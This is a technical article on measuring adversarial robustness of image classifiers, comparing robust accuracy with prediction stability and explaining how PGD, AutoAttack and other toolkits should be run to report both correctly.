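Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts for a classifier with two labels, $-1$ and $+1$. The classifier computes a score $s(x)$ and predicts the label with the same sign. For a random input $X$ with true label $Y$, the product $s(X)Y$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and they count a product of zero as an error. Their three errors are

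$$R_{\text{nat}} = \Pr\big[s(X)Y \leq 0\big]$$

$$R_{\text{rob}} = \Pr\big[\exists X' \in B_\epsilon(X) : s(X')Y \leq 0\big]$$

$$R_{\text{bdy}} = \Pr\big[s(X)Y > 0 \text{ and } \exists X' \in B_\epsilon(X) : s(X)s(X') \leq 0\big]$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the clean error, and the robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is one minus robust accuracy. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies so close to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, that the attacker can reach or cross it. The identity is

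$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The proof starts with the misclassified inputs, which make up the natural error. Each one also counts towards the robust error, because the attacker can leave it unchanged. A correctly classified input counts towards the robust error only if some $X'$ in the budget has $s(X')Y \leq 0$. Since $s(X)Y$ is positive and $Y^2 = 1$, multiplying both sides by $s(X)Y$ gives the equivalent condition $s(X)s(X') \leq 0$. The correctly classified inputs that meet this condition make up the boundary error.

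For the five groups, the identity is $1 - A = (C + D + E) + B$, which holds for any number of labels. In the example, this is 48% = 20% + 28%. The boundary error excludes misclassified inputs near the boundary. Including them would make it equal to one minus prediction stability.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, divide the boundary error further. They write $R_{\text{adv}}$ for the robust error, and $R_{\text{sta}}$, the stability risk, for the share of inputs whose prediction some perturbation changes. Here a superscript $+$ marks a risk measured only on correctly classified inputs, and a superscript $-$ one measured only on misclassified inputs. Their Theorems 4.3 and 4.5 are

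$$R_{\text{adv}} = R_{\text{nat}} + (1 - R_{\text{nat}}) \cdot R_{\text{adv}}^{+}$$

$$R_{\text{sta}} = (1 - R_{\text{nat}}) \cdot R_{\text{adv}}^{+} + R_{\text{nat}} \cdot R_{\text{sta}}^{-}$$

Both results follow from writing the risk over all inputs as a weighted average of the risk on correctly classified inputs, with weight $1 - R_{\text{nat}}$, and the risk on misclassified inputs, with weight $R_{\text{nat}}$. On a correctly classified input, the predicted label is the true label, so a perturbation changes the prediction exactly when it causes an error. The adversarial and stability risks on these inputs therefore both equal $R_{\text{adv}}^{+}$. On misclassified inputs, the adversarial risk is 1 because the error exists without any perturbation, while the stability risk is $R_{\text{sta}}^{-}$, the share of these inputs whose predicted label can change.

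When an attack estimates these risks, $R_{\text{adv}}^{+}$ is the attack success rate $B/(A+B)$, and $R_{\text{sta}}^{-}$ is $(D+E)/(C+D+E)$. The example gives 35% for the first and 80 out of 200, or 40%, for the second:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = 0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.35 = 0.48$$

$$R_{\text{sta}} = 0.80 \times 0.35 + 0.20 \times 0.40 = 0.36$$

Subtracting the second theorem from the first gives the stable errors again:

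$$R_{\text{adv}} - R_{\text{sta}} = R_{\text{nat}} \cdot (1 - R_{\text{sta}}^{-}) = C$$

The product in Theorem 4.3 is helpful because a classifier can have a small boundary error just because it has few correct answers to lose. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy that loses 30% of its correct answers under attack has a boundary error of 27%. So does a classifier with 45% clean accuracy that loses 60% of them, although its correct answers are twice as likely to be lost under attack.

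Tao and colleagues define the hypocritical risk, $R_{\text{hyp}}^{-}$, as the share of misclassified inputs that some perturbation corrects. (The name comes from a "false friend" who alters test images to hide a poor model's mistakes.) Correcting a wrong label always changes it, so $R_{\text{sta}}^{-} \geq R_{\text{hyp}}^{-}$, the inequality that accompanies Theorem 4.5. With two labels they are equal. With more labels, the inequality is strict if perturbations can change some misclassified input's label to another wrong one but not to the true one. The attack in the example corrected 30 of the 200 errors, which proves only that $R_{\text{hyp}}^{-}$ is at least 15% on this test set. An attack that targets the true label might correct more.

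Neither $R_{\text{sta}}^{-}$ nor $R_{\text{hyp}}^{-}$ appears in Theorem 4.3. Moving misclassified images between $C$, $D$ and $E$ doesn't change robust accuracy, so robust accuracy doesn't measure how an attack affects predictions that were already wrong.

### Constant and fragile classifiers

A classifier that gives every image the same label has no images in $B$, $D$ or $E$, so the difference between its stability and robust accuracy equals its clean error. With ten equally large classes, that is 90 points. But if 95% of the test images belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class has 95% clean accuracy, 95% robust accuracy and 100% stability. These figures look excellent, and only a breakdown by class would show that the classifier has not learned to tell the classes apart.

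Mahloujifar and colleagues define the average perturbation needed to change a prediction only for non-constant classifiers, because no perturbation can change a constant classifier's output.

At the other extreme, a classifier might label every clean image correctly and misclassify every one under attack. All its images are in $B$, so clean accuracy is 100% and both robust accuracy and stability are 0%. The difference between stability and robust accuracy is zero, but it would also be zero for a classifier that was always right, even under attack, so a difference of zero doesn't show whether a classifier is vulnerable.

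Zhang and colleagues construct an example where both extremes occur on the same data. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into strips of width $\epsilon$ whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. The attacker may move a point by up to $\epsilon$. Tao and colleagues change the example so that a quarter of the points in the negative strips have a positive label, so even the best possible classifier makes some errors. Both papers compare the most accurate classifier with one that always predicts "positive".

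| Data | Classifier | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ | Robust accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhang and colleagues | Most accurate | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Always positive | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Tao and colleagues | Most accurate | 0% | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Tao and colleagues | Always positive | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 100% |

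The 12.5% for $D$ assumes an attack that changes the prediction wherever it can. In that row, stability minus robust accuracy is zero even though the classifier makes clean errors, because the attacker can correct all of them. Stability is lower than attacked accuracy, which is 12.5%.

Robust accuracy ranks the constant classifier first in both cases, but this is a weak argument for constant classifiers because both budgets are too large. A perturbation as wide as a strip can change the correct label, as five flips could for the two-bit truth. An accurate but fragile image classifier differs because its predictions change while the picture still shows the same thing.

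### Equal robust accuracy, different failures

Three invented classifiers, each tested on 1,000 images, all have a robust accuracy of 50%.

| | Fragile | Steady | Unsteady |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $A$: stays correct | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| $B$: becomes wrong | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| $C$: stable error | 20 | 400 | 50 |
| $D + E$: wrong, label changes | 30 | 50 | 400 |
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 55% | 55% |
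| Prediction stability | 52% | 90% | 55% |
| Attack success rate | 47.4% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Each classifier fails on 500 images. The attack caused 450 of the fragile classifier's failures but only 50 of the steady classifier's, which had misclassified the other 450 images before the attack. Making both classifiers immune to the attack without improving their clean accuracy would raise robust accuracy by at most 45 points for the fragile classifier and five for the steady one. Real classifiers can also have nearly equal robust accuracy but very different clean accuracy. Two CIFAR-10 models in the 2022 paper by Tao and colleagues had robust accuracies of 48.26% and 48.27%, with clean accuracies of 88.13% and 66.53%.

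The steady and unsteady classifiers have the same clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate, but their stability is 90% and 55% respectively. The steady classifier's errors are harder to find, even though its stability score looks better. An operator who flagged every image whose label changes under attack would catch 400 of the unsteady classifier's 450 clean errors but only 50 of the steady classifier's 450. The operator would also wrongly flag 50 correct answers from each classifier.

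## Running PGD so that both numbers are valid

PGD raises a loss that compares the classifier's output with a label the tester chooses. A true-label attack uses the image's true label, and a predicted-label attack uses the label the classifier gave the clean image. These labels are the same for a correctly classified image, so the choice doesn't matter. For a misclassified image they differ, and the choice can determine whether the image ends up as a stable, corrected or shifted error.

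### Two attacks on one wrong prediction

Suppose a two-class classifier takes a single number as input. The clean input is $x = 0$, and the attacker may move it by at most 1. The true class has logit $x$, and the other class always has logit 0.5. At $x = 0$, the true class's logit is 0, which is below 0.5, so the clean prediction is wrong.

The true-label attack lowers $x$ to make the true class less likely. With a step size of 0.25, $x$ reaches $-1$ after four steps. The attack succeeds in raising the loss, from 0.97 to 1.70, but the prediction is the same wrong label as before. The predicted-label attack raises $x$ to make the rival less likely. After three steps $x$ reaches 0.75, where the true class scores 0.75 and the rival 0.5, and after four it reaches $+1$.

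| | $x$ | True-class logit | Rival logit | Prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Clean input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | rival (wrong) |
| After the true-label attack | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | rival (wrong) |
| After the predicted-label attack | +1 | 1 | 0.5 | true class |

A tester who ran only the true-label attack would record an unstable prediction as a stable error, because the attack searched in the wrong direction.

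With more than two labels the two attacks no longer pull in exactly opposite directions, but the true-label attack remains a poor search for changed predictions. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss show why. If the attack uses label $c$, they are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad \text{for } k \neq c$$

Suppose the classifier gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for "deer". The true-label attack puts a weight of −0.7 on the "cat" logit, +0.6 on "dog" and +0.1 on "deer", so its strongest upward push goes to "dog", the wrong label that the classifier already predicts. The predicted-label attack puts −0.4 on "dog", +0.3 on "cat" and +0.1 on "deer", so it pushes "dog" down and pushes "cat", the second most likely label, up the most. The true-label attack may still change the prediction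 from "dog" to "deer" if the same pixel changes raise the "deer" logit faster than the "dog" logit, but it will rarely change it to "cat".

This makes a true-label attack overstate stability. Suppose that in the earlier test set of 1,000 images, a predicted-label attack left 120 of the 200 clean errors stable, corrected 30 and shifted 50. A true-label attack on the same classifier might correct none and shift only 20, leaving 180 wrong labels unchanged. Measured stability would then be 70% instead of 64%, and its difference from robust accuracy would be 18 points instead of 12.

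Robust accuracy would be 52% whether PGD used the true label or the predicted label. The two labels are the same on the 800 correctly classified images, so both attacks have the same loss and gradient there and take identical steps from the same random starts. One predicted-label run is therefore enough to measure both robust accuracy and prediction stability.

### The procedure

```
for each test image x with true label y:
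    p ← f(x)                          # store the clean prediction
    changed ← false
    for each restart:
        x' ← random valid image within the budget around x
        for t = 0, 1, ..., T:
            if t > 0:
                g  ← gradient of L(x', p)     # loss against p, not y
                x' ← project(x' + α · sign(g))
            if f(x') ≠ p:
                changed ← true
                store x' and f(x')
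    correct(x) ← (p = y)
    stable(x)  ← not changed
    robust(x)  ← stable(x) and correct(x)

clean accuracy       ← share of images with correct(x)
prediction stability ← share of images with stable(x)
robust accuracy      ← share of images with robust(x)
```

The attack doesn't use the true label $y$. The tester needs it only afterwards, to check which stable predictions are also correct. An image counts as stable only if no step of any restart changes its prediction, so the tester can stop attacking an image after the first change. The tester can also add other attacks under the same rule, and these can lower stability but not raise it.

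The tester should compute the clean predictions with the same settings used during the attack. Both runs should rescale pixel values the same way and turn off training-only features such as dropout, which randomly switches off units. Otherwise some predictions will differ even on unchanged images.

Checking every step matters because PGD with a fixed step size can find a successful image and then move away from it. Suppose the loss for a one-number input peaks at 0.35, and the prediction differs from the clean one only between 0.25 and 0.45. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.2, the attack moves to 0.2 and then to 0.4, where the prediction changes. The gradient at 0.4 points back towards the peak, so the attack returns to 0.2 and keeps alternating between the two points. A tester who checks only the last image would record a changed prediction after 20 steps and an unchanged one after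 21. The PGD loop in CleverHans, an attack library, runs for the full number of steps requested, so a tester who classifies only the final image can miss an earlier success. APGD, the improved PGD in AutoAttack, detects this kind of oscillation and adjusts its step size.

### Attacked accuracy is the wrong number to report

Many evaluation scripts attack the test set, classify the returned images and print the share with the correct label, which is attacked accuracy. This is usually close to robust accuracy when the attack uses the true label, because such an attack seldom corrects an error, but the two can differ greatly when it uses the predicted label. In the one-number example, clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 0%, but attacked accuracy is 100% because the attack moves the input to a point that the classifier labels correctly.

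When there are only two labels, an attack that changes every prediction on the whole test set makes every correct prediction wrong and every wrong one correct. A classifier with 80% clean accuracy would then have 20% attacked accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. One with 40% clean accuracy would have 60% attacked accuracy, and would seem to improve under attack. The last line of the procedure's loop prevents this mistake by requiring the clean prediction to be correct as well.

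### What the toolkits do with clean errors

AutoAttack first classifies the clean images and attacks only those whose prediction matches the label the tester supplied. Each of its four attacks runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones. If the tester supplies true labels, AutoAttack never attacks a misclassified image and returns it unmodified. This is correct for robust accuracy, since a misclassified image already counts as an error, and it saves time. On a CIFAR-100 model with 66.6% clean accuracy, attacking the misclassified images too would increase the number of images to attack by about half.

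The same shortcut makes the returned images useless for measuring stability, because every clean error keeps its original prediction and so counts as stable. In the 1,000-image example, comparing predictions on the returned images with the clean predictions would give a stability of 52% + 20% = 72%, although a predicted-label attack found 64%.

To measure stability with AutoAttack, the tester can pass the clean predictions in place of the true labels. Every image then matches its label at the start, so the program prints an initial accuracy of 100% and attacks every image. The final "robust accuracy" it prints is prediction stability. The program can also return the final labels, so one call yields all three measures. An image is stable if its final label equals its clean prediction, and robustly correct if both also equal the true label. For the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms, AutoAttack's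 targeted attacks try nine alternative labels per image. These include the true label of every misclassified image on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, but may not on CIFAR-100.

RobustBench lists standard accuracy (its name for clean accuracy) and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but it has no column from which a reader could calculate stability.

Foolbox, another attack library, takes a label for each image and returns a flag for whether the attack succeeded. If the flag compares the final prediction with a true label, it also marks images the model misclassified before the attack, and the share of unflagged images is attacked accuracy. If the tester passes clean predictions as labels instead, that share is the stability measured by that run.

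The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documents a function in *art.utils*, `compute_success`, that takes the clean images, their correct labels and the attacked images, and returns the "percentage of successful adversarial samples". The documentation doesn't define success for an image that the classifier got wrong when clean. The tester can find out by passing the clean images as both the clean and the attacked images. If the function returns the clean error rate, it counts every wrong final label as a success. If it returns zero, it counts either any changed prediction or only a change from correct to wrong. The tester can then pass one misclassified image whose attacked version gets a different wrong label, which is a success only if any changed prediction counts.

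The toolbox also has its own AutoAttack class. According to Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion*, its default attacks are PGD, two untargeted versions of APGD, DeepFool and Square Attack. Croce and Hein's standard set uses targeted attacks that this list lacks, so results from the toolbox's default AutoAttack aren't comparable with the leaderboard. The default budget is 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255.

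Function names can also mislead. In Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.metrics.classification._binary_classification*, `adversarial_accuracy` compares the attacked predictions with the clean predictions if the caller leaves out the true labels, so it then measures the share of unchanged predictions. The safest course with any toolkit is to use it only to generate the attacked images, store the three labels for each image, and calculate the measures outside it.

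### Label leaking

Attacking the predicted label first became common for a different reason, to keep networks from inferring the true label from the attack itself. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2017), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained networks on images altered by a single gradient step against the true label. Some of these networks then scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. A single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way that depends on the true label, so a network can learn to infer the label from the change. The paper calls this label leaking and advises against using the true label in single-step attacks.

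The problem arose from training against one-step attacks. PGD with many steps changes images in a way that is much harder to recognise. One-step training can still make attacked images easier to classify, as it did in the collapses that Gui and colleagues studied.

Some libraries can run an attack without labels from the tester. The web page *adversarial attacks pytorch* compares a PGD call that passes the images and their labels with an Adversarial Robustness Toolbox call that passes only the images. Without supplied labels, an untargeted attack must use the classifier's own predictions as the labels. Two scripts that look equivalent can therefore give the same robust accuracy but different stability.

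### Weak attacks inflate both numbers

A weak attack inflates robust accuracy, stability and the share of stable errors, and it is easy to run one by accident. The code comparison just mentioned uses a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and four steps. Starting from the clean image, four steps are just enough to reach the edge of the budget. If a random start puts a colour value at the wrong edge, four steps only return it to its clean value, and reaching the opposite edge takes eight. Someone who copied these settings for an evaluation would get inflated results.

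More steps don't help if the gradient itself is misleading, a condition called gradient masking. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found it in one of the most common training methods. Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in the 2019 paper that also split robust error into natural and boundary error. It trains a classifier to be accurate on clean images while keeping its outputs on clean and altered images close together. Li and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-100 repeatedly with identical settings, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs compare as follows, with accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255:

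| | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Regular run | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable run | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable network is more robust than the other network under PGD, but only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy is nearly two thirds lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Square Attack tries random changes and uses only the classifier's outputs, so it has less information than PGD and should normally do worse. When it does much better, PGD is failing because the gradients it follows are unreliable.

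Li and colleagues called a run unstable when accuracy under PGD exceeded accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points. With their default settings, which put a weight of 3 on keeping the outputs together, seven of ten runs were unstable. When they lowered the weight to 1, all ten were unstable, and when they raised it to 6, none were. On CIFAR-10 they found only one unstable run in 18. Someone who uses ten-step PGD to choose which version of a network to keep is most at risk of being misled, because this check favours versions whose robustness PGD overestimates.

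They also tested whether PGD had finished its search. If $x^k$ is the image after $k$ steps, their measure is

$$\text{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\delta \in S} \big\langle x + \delta - x^k,\ \nabla_x L(x^k) \big\rangle$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. This is the largest further rise in the loss that the current gradient promises anywhere in the budget. In the one-number example, the predicted-label attack stands at $x = 0.5$ after two steps. The gradient there is 0.5 and the edge is another 0.5 away, so the measure is 0.25. At $x = 1$ it is zero, because the attack has gone as far as it can. In the unstable runs the measure rose sharply while accuracy under PGD hardly moved. When Li and colleagues added random noise to a few training batches after each such rise, the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack fell from 14.7 points to 4.5, about the same as in regular runs. The measure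 can't prove that a search succeeded, however, since it is also zero when the gradient vanishes and PGD never moves.

The loss function matters even where nobody suspects masking, and not only on the CIFAR-100 classifier described earlier. With a budget of 8/255, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured the robust accuracy of a classifier for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, at 37.43% with cross-entropy APGD and 31.28% with the targeted version. For a CIFAR-10 classifier of the same design the gap was three points. The targeted version took five times as long on TinyImageNet. Their hybrid attack, which starts with cross-entropy and then switches to another loss, reached 31.40% in the time of the cheap attack. The second loss, written here for a predicted-label attack on the stored prediction $p$, is

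$$L_{\text{DLR}}(x, p) = -\frac{z_p - \max_{i \neq p} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so a very confident classifier can't shrink its gradient to nothing as it can with cross-entropy. The loss needs at least three labels.

Even AutoAttack's gradient attacks can fail. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with an extra network in front of them. These classifiers resisted both PGD and AutoAttack's gradient attacks, including one whose inventors had claimed it was resilient to gradient masking. The paper attributes the resistance to masking. The extra network was fully differentiable, so being able to compute a gradient through the whole model doesn't make that gradient useful.

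### Randomised models

If a defence adds random noise or chooses at random among several networks, a single changed prediction is no longer enough to show that an image is unstable. Suppose a classifier labels an image "cat" 95% of the time however the attacker alters it within the budget. If the tester checks the prediction 100 times during an attack, the chance of seeing at least one other label is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. The tester would then count the image as unstable, although the attack had no effect.

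The tester needs a fixed label to compare with, such as the most frequent label over many evaluations of the clean image. The tester should evaluate each candidate image the same number of times before counting its prediction as changed. Running the same test on unmodified images shows how often the label changes by chance.

Randomness also disturbs the search, because each gradient reflects one random draw. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many draws before each step. AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised models that averages over 20 draws. The leaderboard doesn't accept such models, but *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* warns that users may run AutoAttack on them without knowing AutoAttack's limits.

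Averaging can also help against a deterministic defence that makes gradients erratic. SecML-Torch's tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients* covers one such defence, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. An attack designed for this defence later showed that it had only made adversarial examples harder to find, without eliminating them.

### Leaving out the clean errors

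Some studies avoid the choice of label by attacking only images that the classifier gets right. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* ran a true-label PGD attack on 3,000 correctly classified images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, for each of three models with clean accuracies between 84% and 92%. It recorded the first step at which the prediction differed from the true label. The paper left out misclassified images because they have failed before any step, so including them would mix errors the model already made with errors the attack caused. It adds that they could skew the averages with "trivially stable" behaviour.

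The filter suits that purpose, but a tester can't measure the stability of a whole test set this way. Among correctly classified images, the difference between stability and robust accuracy is always zero. The share that survives is also higher than robust accuracy. One of the three models, trained against PGD with a budget of 0.2, has 84.43% clean accuracy and 68.24% robust accuracy at that budget. Among the images it classifies correctly, 80.8% survive the attack. (The paper correctly calculated robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images, taking the worst of three restarts for each.)

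### Symptoms of a faulty run

Several mistakes leave traces in the results.

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| "Robust accuracy" is higher than clean accuracy | The tester reported attacked accuracy, which includes corrected errors |
| Stability is below 100% with a budget of zero | The classifier is random, or the clean predictions come from different settings |
| Stability is lower than robust accuracy | The two numbers come from different images or different attack runs |
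| Stability minus robust accuracy equals the clean error exactly | The attack skipped the misclassified images, or used their true labels and changed none of them |
| Stability equals robust accuracy although the classifier makes clean errors | The tester left out the misclassified images, or the attack changed every wrong prediction |
| Either number rises with more steps or a larger budget | The tester checked only the last image of each run, or the search is getting stuck |
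| Square Attack breaks many more images than PGD | Gradient masking |
| Altered images differ from the originals by more than the budget | The projection is missing, or the budget and the pixels use different scales |

Testers can also check PGD at a very large budget, where they can work out upper limits for both numbers in advance. With a budget of half the pixel range, every image can be turned into the same grey square. A deterministic classifier always gives that square the same label, say "bird". Every image with a different true label therefore has at least one perturbation that the classifier gets wrong, so with ten equally large classes the true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. Stability can't exceed the share of clean images that the classifier labels "bird". If robust accuracy under PGD is 40% at this budget, the search is failing, and its results at 8/255 shouldn't be trusted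 either.

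## Attacking inputs the model already gets wrong

Most robustness tests don't record what happens to a misclassified image under attack. In experiments first released in 2020 and published in 2022, Tao and colleagues measured how many of a classifier's mistakes small perturbations can correct. For most of the classifiers in their main comparison, the perturbations corrected more than half.

### PGD in reverse

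Tao and colleagues call an altered image a hypocritical example if the classifier got the original wrong, gets the altered version right, and the change stays within the budget. They searched for such images with PGD, but lowered the loss against the true label instead of raising it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^t - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

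The helpful attack differs from a true-label attack only in the minus sign before $\alpha$. With two labels, it takes exactly the same steps on a misclassified image as a predicted-label attack, because lowering the wrong label's probability raises the right one's. With more labels, the two attacks differ. In the earlier example of a cat labelled "dog" (0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.1 for "deer"), a predicted-label attack pushes "deer" up a little, while the helpful attack pushes it down.

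The main experiments used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The attacks took 20 steps of size 2/255 with full knowledge of the network. Tao and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed digits. They trained networks with standard training, with Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, and with TRADES. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

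| Dataset | Training | Clean | Adversarial | Helpfully perturbed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.38 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 84.08 | 51.98 | 96.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 81.05 | 53.32 | 95.17 |
| SVHN | Standard | 96.57 | 0.32 | 99.99 |
| SVHN | PGD | 93.37 | 56.29 | 99.45 |
| SVHN | TRADES | 90.69 | 59.78 | 98.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 76.64 | 0.01 | 99.96 |
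| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 59.19 | 28.21 | 84.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 57.27 | 30.00 | 82.88 |
| TinyImageNet | Standard | 64.03 | 0.02 | 100.00 |
| TinyImageNet | PGD | 47.23 | 22.03 | 71.95 |
| TinyImageNet | TRADES | 47.86 | 22.03 | 75.04 |

With standard training, the helpful attack corrected almost every mistake. *Amicable Aid* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) found the same with three other networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Clean accuracy ranged from 69% to 79%, and helpful perturbations raised it to 100.0% in all six cases. The paper used a larger budget of 0.05, or about 13 colour levels, and didn't test any adversarially trained networks.

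With a perturbation budget of 10, which is no limit on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy on ImageNet was lower, at 78% to 92%. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the best achievable accuracy can't have fallen. The search got worse because its steps were 200 times as large.

### A ceiling on the stable errors

The helpful attack stays within the budget, so any stable error is still wrong afterwards. The share of stable errors, $C$, therefore has an upper limit:

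$$\text{Prediction stability} - \text{Robust accuracy} = C \leq 1 - \text{Accuracy on helpfully perturbed inputs}$$

Tao and colleagues don't derive this limit, but it follows from their figures. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the limit is 100 − 96.92 = 3.08 points. The network's clean error is 15.92%, so at least 12.84 points, or four fifths of its mistakes, are fragile.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to all eight adversarially trained networks. The last column is the attack success rate.

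| Dataset | Training | Clean error (%) | Ceiling on stable errors (points) | Errors corrected (%) | Correct answers broken (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 15.92 | 3.08 | 80.7 | 38.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 18.95 | 4.83 | 74.5 | 34.2 |
| SVHN | PGD | 6.63 | 0.55 | 91.7 | 39.7 |
| SVHN | TRADES | 9.31 | 1.10 | 88.2 | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 40.81 | 15.13 | 62.9 | 52.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 42.73 | 17.12 | 59.9 | 47.6 |
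| TinyImageNet | PGD | 52.77 | 28.05 | 46.8 | 53.4 |
| TinyImageNet | TRADES | 52.14 | 24.96 | 52.1 | 54.0 |

A weak attack overstates robust accuracy, but it can't push this ceiling below the true share of stable errors. If the helpful attack misses a perturbation that would have worked, the ceiling is only higher than necessary. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, Tao and colleagues got a ceiling of 11.04 points with a single gradient step, 3.08 with 20 steps of PGD, and 3.05 with 100 steps. An attack by Carlini and Wagner, which uses a different loss, lowered it to 2.71.

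These figures also limit the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's prediction stability to at most 55.06%, because robust accuracy is at most 51.98% and stable errors are at most 3.08%. A tester misled by the AutoAttack shortcut described earlier would count all 15.92 percentage points of clean error as stable and report 67.9% stability at the same robust accuracy.

There is no corresponding lower limit. Images that stayed wrong under the helpful attack may have changed to another wrong label, or might change under a predicted-label attack, so there may be no stable errors. True robust accuracy may also be lower than the PGD figure. Tao and colleagues defined a stability risk but didn't report it for these networks, so the networks' stability remains unmeasured.

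The ceilings for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are probably much looser than those for CIFAR-10, because the helpful attack succeeds only if it moves an image to one particular label out of 100 or 200. The 28 points for TinyImageNet are therefore weak evidence that mistakes on that dataset are steadier.

Training also makes a large difference. Tao and colleagues trained both of the CIFAR-10 networks mentioned earlier with TRADES, but gave the term that keeps clean and perturbed outputs close a weight of 1 for the first network and 80 for the second. The networks' robust accuracies are nearly equal, at 48.26% and 48.27%, but their accuracies under helpful perturbations are 98.88% and 80.25%. Stable errors can therefore make up at most 1.12% of inputs for the first network and 19.75% for the second, so their stability could be as high as 49% and 68% respectively.

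Merkli and colleagues warn that robust models are often both robust and wrong on many inputs, which seems to conflict with a ceiling of three points. The budget may explain part of the disagreement, since the CIFAR-10 result in their abstract uses 1/255, an eighth of the budget here. A smaller budget gives the attacker fewer ways to change a wrong prediction, so the share of stable errors can only stay the same or grow.

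### Mistakes that no attack can correct

Tao and colleagues also tested $\ell_\infty$-dist nets, for which they could prove that some mistakes cannot be corrected. In these networks, changing every colour value by at most $\epsilon$ changes every logit by at most $\epsilon$, so an attacker can at best lower the highest logit by $\epsilon$ and raise the true label's logit by $\epsilon$. If the two logits are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, no perturbation within the budget makes the prediction correct.

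On CIFAR-10, one such network had a clean error of 43.34%. PGD corrected 47.07% of the mistakes, and the proof rules out correction for 37.24%, which leaves about 16% undecided. (The paper says that "nearly half" of the errors are safe from correction, which is generous given its own figures.)

An uncorrectable mistake isn't necessarily stable, since the attacker may still be able to move it to a third label. Applying the same argument to the two highest logits shows that the prediction is stable if they are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, because no other label can then overtake the predicted one. Counting the misclassified images that pass this check would give a lower bound on the share of stable errors, but the paper doesn't include that count.

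### Wrong answers change more easily than right ones

On CIFAR-10, the helpful attack corrected 81% of the PGD-trained network's mistakes, while the adversarial attack turned only 38% of its correct answers into mistakes. The helpful attack succeeded more often even though it had to reach the one correct label and the adversarial attack could end at any of nine wrong ones. On TinyImageNet, the two rates are about equal, although the adversarial attack has 199 acceptable labels and the helpful attack still has one.

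Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the fragility of mistakes more directly with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction to any other label. Across MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, misclassified images needed significantly smaller changes on average than correctly classified ones. This held for both standard and adversarial training, and the mistakes moved closer to the decision boundary as training went on. Prediction stability also counts any change of label, but an average distance doesn't show how many images can be made to change label within a given perturbation budget.

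A fragile prediction is some evidence of a mistake even when the classifier's confidence is high, so fragility is useful for finding mistakes when there are no labels. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) compares the size of the perturbation needed to change a prediction with the size expected from the classifier's confidence. It reports that searching where the perturbation is smaller than expected finds confident mistakes more often than the confidence scores predict.

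### Why the true label is within reach

To change a prediction, an attacker has to raise another label's logit above the predicted label's. The easiest label to use is usually the one with the second-highest logit. When a trained classifier gets an image wrong, the true label's logit is often only slightly lower than the predicted label's, because training raised the true label's logit on similar images.

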